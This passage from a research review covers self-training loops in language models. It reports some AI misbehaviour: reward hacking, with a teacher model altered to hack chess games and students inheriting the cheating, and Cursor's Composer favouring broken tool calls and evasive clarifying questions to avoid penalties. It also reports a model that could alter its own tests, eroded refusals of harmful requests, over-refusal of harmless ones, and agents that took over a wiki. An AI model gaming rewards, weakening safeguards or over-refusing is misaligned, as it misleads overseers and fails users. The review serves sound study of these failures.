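At a leak rate of 5%, the lowest tested, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate, but 0.004 at 40%. A developer watching only held-out accuracy would therefore have had no warning of the collapse, although the training gap had already widened at 5%. Measuring that gap requires true outputs for some of the training tasks, but they are needed only for monitoring the loop, not for training.

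The collapse took even longer to show up in an average over several kinds of test. At a 40% leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

The share of bad data in the training set depends on how often the proposer fails as well as on the filter's leak rate. If half the proposer's programs fail and the filter lets through 5% of those failures, about 5% of the admitted programs are bad. If nine in ten fail, the same leak rate makes 31% of them bad. A loop whose proposer is getting worse can therefore fill up with bad tasks even if its filter stays as reliable as before. This may be why loops tolerate so little error compared with ordinary training. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time did little damage, but the tasks in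 that study were fixed in advance.

They also tried opening the gate late, with no leak for 150 steps and a 5% leak afterwards. This had no effect at first, but by step 450 accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that stayed strict. This is odd because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Either a late leak is worse than an early one, for reasons nobody has explained, or runs at this leak rate vary a lot. The second seems more likely, and if so, the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously.

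With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training set late in the run, and learning stalled. Letting in failed programs relieved this shortage only after the model had collapsed. The paper suggests occasionally adding outside tasks instead.

### Changing the algorithm or stopping early

A gate can't help when every task is valid and every answer is graded accurately. Lin (2026) studied that case in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* by training Qwen-2.5 models on programming problems, with a reward of 1 if the code passed its tests and 0 if it didn't. In one 200-step run, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell almost to zero.

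That run used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the weights to make a sampled answer more likely, in proportion to the answer's reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, passing programs become more likely and failing ones have no direct effect. GRPO first subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. If four programs out of 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25 (before any division by the standard deviation). The negative values mean that the update also makes the failing programs less likely.

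Lin compared the two algorithms with and without early stopping, using chains of ten 20-step training runs. Each run normally starts from the previous run's final checkpoint. With early stopping, it starts from the previous run's best checkpoint and is limited to three steps more than that run took to reach its peak, with a minimum of eight. This rule needs a trustworthy score, unlike ATRI's, which measures how much new information the data contain.

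| Method (7B model) | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each nearly doubled the final score of plain REINFORCE. Combining them beat GRPO alone by about three points in two of three chains. The third chain did well through its ninth run, but its score fell to zero in the tenth.

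The early-stopping result comes from only three chains, and Lin's own results show how misleading so small a sample can be. Another method, which reviews each finished run and decides whether to keep its result, led plain REINFORCE by 14.1 points after three chains but by about two after five.

Lin reports 25.0% for the untrained 7B model, which is higher than all four averages in the table. On those figures, the best methods mostly limited how much training lowered the score. But the scores depend heavily on how they were measured. After chains of five runs, plain REINFORCE scored 12.3% in one of Lin's evaluations and 41.5% in another.

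#### The fall from the peak

GRPO didn't stop the models from declining within a run. The average fall from a run's highest score to its last was 17.6 points with REINFORCE and 16.5 with GRPO. Lin concludes that GRPO helps between runs, by passing on more of what the model learned in each one, but barely changes the rise and fall within a run.

The first part of that fits the data, since final scores drifted downwards along the REINFORCE chains but not the GRPO ones. The average gap of 17 points is harder to interpret because, as with DiverseEvol's best scores, picking the highest of several noisy results exaggerates the peak. If each of a run's 20 scores had a random error with a standard deviation of nine points, that alone would produce an average gap of about 17. Lin doesn't report the size of the error, so some or even most of the gap may not be a decline. Random error can't explain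 a fall from 81% to almost nothing, but GRPO was never tested in a run that long.

Lin also restarted training from different points in the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the checkpoint from step 50 reached 81%, the one from step 100 reached 77%, and the one from step 150 ended at zero. These are single runs, but they suggest that a model can recover from a partial decline and that waiting longer makes recovery harder.

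A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either. In three successive runs of 50 steps, plain REINFORCE ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, while REINFORCE with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin's explanation is that each run's penalty held the model close to the previous run's final state, which was already damaged.

On the smaller 3B model, by contrast, the method that reviews each finished run did best, at 9.5%, ahead of early stopping (8.2%), GRPO (6.8%) and plain REINFORCE (4.9%). A remedy that works at one size may therefore be the wrong choice at another. Lin tested only two sizes of one model family, apart from a single run on Gemma-3-4B that peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero.

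## Effects on safety behaviour

The experiments covered so far measured ability, such as solving mathematics problems or writing working programs. A self-training loop can also change how a model responds to harmful requests, and the rewards and data gates described above don't check for this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that goes in an unintended and harmful direction. The term also covers agents that change their own memory or tools, but only the paper's experiments on model weights involve training data.

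### Before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues tested four published Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI, more than 21,000 from SALAD-Bench and 160 requests for malware from RedCode-Gen. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe before and after self-training, except for RedCode-Gen, where it shows the percentage of requests that the model clearly refused.

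| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. A drop of four or five points on HarmBench represents only about 20 requests and could be due to chance, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance for its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points.

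A lower safe rate doesn't always mean that a model refuses less. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe, including answers that gave some prohibited content but didn't fully do what the user wanted. A model's safe rate could therefore fall just because the model got better at carrying out instructions. RedCode-Gen avoids this problem because it counts only clear refusals. The 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-training and one afterwards.

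Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps, starting from the 7B Base and Coder models, and tested on HarmBench every ten steps to see when the decline happens. The safe rate trended downwards over the run. They conclude that the damage is cumulative, so stopping earlier should limit it but would also give up some of the gain in ability.

Two other systems became less safe. AgentGen uses language models to write simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. After this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct behaved safely in fewer of the 2,000 cases in Agent-SafetyBench. SEAgent, which operates a computer, practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. On 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of that increase may come from greater skill, since its success rate on ordinary tasks rose by about 18 to 28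 points. But Shao and colleagues also found that the agent carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and clicked on phishing websites it used to avoid.

### The circuit-anchor study

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started from models that almost always refused harmful requests. They ran two loops for 500 steps each: Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, which uses GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning. They then measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. These are the results for EVOL-RL:

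| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22% | 72.13% |

Absolute Zero had a similar effect. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then levelled off at around 70% to 75%. They can fall further in a longer run. Gemma-2-2B's rate fell to 61.24% after 5,000 steps.

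Their remedy is to find the parts of the model that produce refusals and hold them in place while the rest trains. First, a separate network called a transcoder rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature gets a score for how much it contributes to a refusal:

score = (change in log-probability of refusing per unit of the feature) × (the feature's activity)

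If a feature has an activity of 2.0 and each unit adds 0.3 to the log-probability of refusing, its score is 0.6. The "safety circuit" is the set of features that score highly across three collections of harmful prompts, and it contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features. During self-training, each update becomes

new weights = old weights + η · (g_ability − λ · g_anchor)

Here η is the learning rate and g_ability is the update the loop would normally make. The anchor loss is the KL divergence between the circuit's activity in the original model and in the current one. Its gradient is g_anchor, and subtracting this pulls the circuit back towards its original behaviour, with a strength set by the constant λ. Because the anchor loss always compares the current model with the original, the anchor doesn't weaken over the rounds as R-Zero's KL penalty does.

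With the anchor, refusals stayed above 95% and ability scores hardly changed. On Gemma-2-9B, the ability score was 64.58 with the anchor and 64.72 without it. On Gemma-2-2B after 5,000 steps, it was 45.37 with the anchor and 45.82 without it. Adding a penalty from a separate safety model to the reward instead protected refusals less well and reduced the gain in ability.

The more noticeable drawback may be that the model refuses harmless requests, which the ability scores don't measure. Liu and colleagues chose a value of λ that kept the refusal rate "below 18%" on 1,000 ordinary instructions. Near that limit, the model would refuse about one harmless request in six, which few users would accept.

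The exact figures may not be reliable. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and the value matters because its test on Llama reached only about 90% refusals at 0.5. It also reports 69.85% for two different models. No whole number of refusals out of 520 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several runs.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor loss is at most ε, the average refusal probability changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The proof treats refusals as depending mainly on the circuit. But when they switched the circuit off completely in Llama, the model still refused 48.7% of harmful requests, so other parts of the model seem to contribute. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that language models have several overlapping refusal circuits, and that the one it traced in Llama-3-8B gradually changed during safety training. An anchor fixed at the start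 might therefore protect only one of these circuits, although it worked well in these experiments.

### Is self-selected data to blame?

Neither study shows that a model became less safe because it chose or wrote its own training data. Showing that would require training a second model with the same starting weights, algorithm and number of steps, but on similar tasks from an outside source. If refusals fell equally in both models, the cause would be training on such tasks, regardless of their source.

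Training only on harmless tasks is likely to weaken a model's safety behaviour somewhat. Every task in Absolute Zero is a harmless coding problem, so the model never earns a reward for refusing, and the same would be true if people had written the problems. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) documents weaker safeguards in models after ordinary reasoning training on harmless data.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in safety under Absolute Zero and found nothing explicitly harmful in the problems and solutions generated during a run that started from Qwen2.5-7B Coder. They then fine-tuned the original Coder model directly on the run's correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the Absolute Zero model. They suggest that "optimization pressure" may be a main cause. The result shows that the training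 method matters, but both models trained on self-generated data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that data from the effect of training on code.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that training on checkable tasks need not weaken safeguards. It reports that, on five safety benchmarks, reinforcement learning with automatic checks could improve reasoning while maintaining or strengthening safeguards. It also proves that a KL penalty prevents any loss of safety under certain conditions. Absolute Zero uses automatic checks too, so its results need some further explanation. The cause could be the self-written tasks, differences in the models, or how tightly training holds them to their starting point, and only a direct comparison could separate these explanations.

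The two studies also differ in how much safety training their models started with. The Base models in the first table had only been pretrained, and the Coder models lack the "Instruct" label that Qwen gives its instruction-tuned versions. Their initial refusals of malware requests probably came from pretraining, which is plausible because *SafeEvo* found working refusal circuits in models before any safety training. If so, most of Shao and colleagues' results don't show the loss of trained safeguards. AgentGen's starting model and all of Liu and colleagues' models were instruction-tuned, so their results are better evidence about that loss.

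Adding safety examples can repair some of the damage, whatever caused it. After self-training, Shao and colleagues trained the 7B Base model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised its HarmBench safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%. This recovered 13 of the 18 safe responses lost in self-training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, mixing as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning into the training data made harmful requests rarely succeed, with no loss of reasoning ability. Both approaches need examples from outside the self-training loop. The second seems to need fewer, but the studies used different models and tests.

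### Subliminal learning

Filtering out harmful text does not always keep self-made data safe. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seem unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
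2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" with the same original weights trains on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect usually depends on the two models having the same starting weights. In the original experiments, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

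Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why. In simplified form, let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. On any training data, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first update is η · JᵀJd, with η again the learning rate. The part of this update that points towards the teacher is proportional to

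d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If their outputs differ at all, the step moves the student closer, and the teacher's other traits may transfer along with its way of writing numbers. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers only the first update, so later steps may move the student in other directions.

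STaR meets the conditions for this effect, since each round fine-tunes the original model on solutions written by its descendant. Restarting from the original weights would normally let a developer remove a mistake by deleting the bad examples, but here there may be no bad examples to delete. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the numbers that the teacher tended to write first. Students trained on these artificial lists showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. The trait can therefore pass through slight differences in how often certain numbers appear, which a data gate can't detect by checking examples one at a time.

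Rewriting the data may work better than filtering it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removed the effect. However, paraphrasing could introduce errors into worked solutions. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on prevention as still limited.

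Shao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also fits these conditions, because the original Coder model trained on solutions written by its own descendants. If those descendants had already become less safe, subliminal learning could explain part of the fall to 52.25%, but the ordinary effect of fine-tuning on harmless data could explain it equally well. Repeating the experiment with correct solutions from an unrelated model would help distinguish these explanations.

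### How easily traits spread

Subliminal learning is fragile in some settings. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%.

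A model can pass on more than simple preferences to models trained on its output. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model to cheat at chess by hacking the game, then trained student models on number lists it had written. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been altered to cheat. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

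Another of their experiments is closer to a self-evolving instruction set, because the student saw only ordinary text. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. After removing anything about counting or spelling, they trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trait survives many rounds of training. The researchers trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students on number lists, starting each from the same base model. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first student did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model never did. These figures are averages over three chains. The researchers chose two of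 the chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's lists passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teacher's. When Vo and colleagues added the students' differences to the base model's activity, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, even with the empty prompt. A safety test that uses a different prompt from training could therefore miss a trait the model still has.

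Repeatedly training models on their own outputs doesn't usually strengthen their traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and harmful advice, and repeatedly trained on their outputs without filtering the trait out. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait usually stayed level or faded. It grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs on generated documents. Where ordinary fine-tuning strengthened a trait, the writing generally became less coherent, and one model ended up producing little except emojis.

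The exception was DPO with weights carried over from round to round, where traits such as superstitious optimism grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. This growth mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original weights. Self-Rewarding also uses DPO and continues from the latest weights. However, Roe and colleagues marked a newer model's answers as better than an older model's (usually the original's), which directly rewards moving away from the older model. Self-Rewarding compares answers from the same model, so a trait should grow this way only if the model's own scoring favours it.

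## Reports from deployed models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more and more often in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's unusually full account of the habit, traces it to a reward for sounding nerdy that happened to favour these metaphors.

### How OpenAI found the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, which the team didn't find especially alarming.

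Mentions of the creatures rose more with GPT-5.4 than before, which led to a new analysis of where they were appearing. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without that personality. If the models had copied a fashion from the internet, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly.

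The prompt partly explained the goblins but not why they were increasing, so the team examined the reinforcement learning that taught the models to adopt personalities. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the outputs with either word.

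That figure is the share of datasets in which the creatures had an advantage, not the size of the advantage. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, which could be as few as 21, with creatures ahead in 16. Even then, a reward unaffected by creatures would put them ahead in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about once in 75 tries. The comparison also doesn't show that the words themselves earned the higher scores, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Training would make goblins more common whether the reward favored the words or the playfulness.

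### What the data show about the loop

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also spread to answers without it. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% without it.

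OpenAI then describes how such a habit can feed itself:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word in more of the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to use the word.

The audit and the tracked rates support the first three steps, although OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The evidence for the last two is weaker. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples contained the tics or how much those examples changed the model.

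GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This doesn't settle whether reuse contributed to the increase, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause. If the same reward was still in use, reinforcement learning alone could have produced the increase. To measure the effect of reuse, OpenAI would have to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, leaving the creature examples out for one of them. It doesn't report having done this.

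### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

This was too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice and was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders could read it on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained why it was there.

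An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, but a list of words will miss any creature that isn't on it, and a model that has learned to write whimsical metaphors may use a different animal. A word list can also remove too much, since deleting every example that mentioned a frog would mostly have removed ordinary text. OpenAI's account has no figures for a model trained after the fixes.

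### Llama 2 and rhyming verse

Meta had reported a different problem three years earlier, in which the model got worse at a skill. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers, a method called rejection sampling. Meta trained the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and collected more of those choices as the rounds went on.

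Up to V3, Meta selected training answers only from the version immediately before. V3, trained only on V2's answers, "struggled more than previous versions to compose rhyming lines in poems", even though the models were improving overall. For later versions, Meta included the best answers from all earlier versions. The paper reports that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem.

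*Llama 2* gives no figures for the loss or the recovery. The team noticed the loss through what the paper calls qualitative analysis, which presumably means reading the poems. According to the paper, each version started again from the base model, so the damage probably came from the data and not from inherited weights. The recovery after Meta brought back old answers fits the TinyStories finding that keeping old data limits the damage. But later rounds also had new human preferences, better reward models and more prompts, any of which could have helped V4 to rhyme.

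To save money, Meta's team chose between candidate models mainly by the reward model's scores. Those scores would have been a poor way to detect that Llama 2 was getting worse at rhyme, because by that measure it overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and harmlessness at about the same time.

Newer models can rhyme well but tend to repeat themselves. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms. The models had large rhyming vocabularies but kept returning to a small number of rhymes, words and opening phrases. This looks like narrowing, but a survey of finished models can't show whether reused output or some other part of training caused it.

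### Llama 3

For its next generation of models, Meta relied much more on text written by its own models and disclosed far more about how it checked that text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of tuning and says that models generated most of the data used in them. For each prompt collected from people, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers and a reward model selected one. In every round, people also compared answers from different models and sometimes edited the better answer to improve it.

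Models may keep improving after six rounds. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Llama 2 went through five rounds and Nvidia's Nemotron four, and nobody knows whether there's a ceiling. The newsletter suggests that practical constraints mostly determine the number of rounds, partly because annotation companies deliver their data in batches.

In the early rounds of Llama 3's fine-tuning, the data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, and the model apologised too much. Meta removed or rewrote some examples using fixed rules. For phrases such as "I'm sorry", it adjusted how often they appeared instead of deleting them all, which makes sense because an apology is sometimes appropriate.

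Programming data caused more trouble. The smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, improved a lot when they trained on data from a larger model. But when the largest model, with 405 billion weights, trained on its own data, this didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta's remedy was to check the code by running it. The process went like this:

1. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of existing code.
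2. It wrote a solution to each problem, along with tests for that solution.
3. Programs checked the solution's syntax and style, then ran the tests.
4. If anything failed, the model saw the error and tried again.
5. Only conversations that passed every check entered the training set.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a process in which the model wrote solutions to programming problems, tested them, and tried to correct the ones that failed. The process produced about a million conversations. Around 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after correction. But the model also wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change the test instead of the code. Running a program reliably shows whether it crashes, but if the model had misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding could end up in both the solution and the test. The paper acknowledges that the process doesn't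 guarantee correct code.

Some answers contained only fragments of code, which Meta couldn't run. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded these answers on correctness and style, with one point available for each, and at first Meta kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had narrowed the training set by removing too many of the hard prompts. In response, Meta revised some of the hardest answers until they passed.

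Meta also removed near-duplicates. It grouped similar conversations, ranked each group by quality and difficulty, and then went down the ranking, keeping a conversation only if it wasn't too similar to those already kept. Unlike DiverseEvol's distance rule, this method doesn't prioritize garbled examples for being unusual.

### DeepSeek-R1 and later models

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied more on answer keys. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Its pass@1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training lasted 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions including repeats, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on DAPO peaked before 10,000. DeepSeek had real answers to check against and a far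 larger model, and both probably helped.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero drifted in a way its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek reused its models' output at two points while training R1. First, it used R1-Zero's reasoning to help create the few thousand examples that R1 was initially trained on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators corrected that reasoning beforehand. Then, after a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the new model and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000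 more for tasks such as writing and translation, partly from the data it had used for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

A simple rule could not check every answer in the 600,000 examples, so for some, DeepSeek-V3 compared the new model's answer with a reference answer. This check is weaker than running a program but stronger than asking a model to judge without a reference, as Self-Rewarding does.

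*DeepSeek-R1* also describes the limits of learned rewards. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400. Using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the model earns higher scores without giving better answers.

Lambert (2025), in a textbook on RLHF, describes Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo as following much the same recipe, but says the practical details of rejection sampling are not well documented. One small experiment shows how much those details can matter. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,181 examples of its own work as an agent. Without a filter, the model's average score over five benchmarks fell well below its starting point, to 0.205. With the same number of examples chosen by rejection sampling, the average rose above the starting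 point, to 0.421. About half of the difference between the two results came from a single benchmark, and the experiment covered only one round. Still, it suggests that even a strong model can get worse when trained on a thousand or so of its own unfiltered attempts.

### Learning from users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts the reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. A round takes about five hours, so up to 144 could fit in a month, compared with six rounds in all of Llama 3's tuning.

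Cursor compared model versions by giving them to different users at the same time. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after score because both versions face similar users and tasks. But it doesn't show what happens to the model's other abilities over a hundred rounds.

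Jackson and colleagues also describe two failures. One shows that discarding a bad example in reinforcement learning can protect the behaviour that produced it from being penalised. Composer works partly through tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, valid attempts earned penalties and broken calls earned none, so training shifted the model towards broken calls. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

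In the second failure, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward before the rate fell too far.

For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor used a method that resembles STaR's hints. Where the model had called a tool that didn't exist, the program inserted a reminder listing the available tools. This changed the probabilities of the model's next words, and training moved the model towards the new probabilities for that turn. The correction came from the reminder, even though the model supplied the probabilities.

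All these pipelines use outside information, whether human preferences, reference answers, test results or users' reactions. None is a closed loop, so their success doesn't show that a closed loop would be safe.

### What companies leave out

Published failures are probably a small and unusual sample. Users noticed "goblin" because it is a strange word, and a program could count it. Users have much less to complain about when a type of answer slowly disappears. Meta learned about the missing rhymes only because someone examined the poems.

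Outsiders have little chance of finding such losses themselves. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, based on the company's description of its o3 and o4-mini models. That description lists public information, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate", but not how much of the data OpenAI's own models wrote.

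Disclosure may be improving. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't told the public about an incident involving its agents and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) describes the resulting framework, under which OpenAI intends to publish reports sooner, even when it hasn't explained or fixed the behaviour. However, the reports are voluntary, and a gradual loss of variety might not count as misaligned behaviour.
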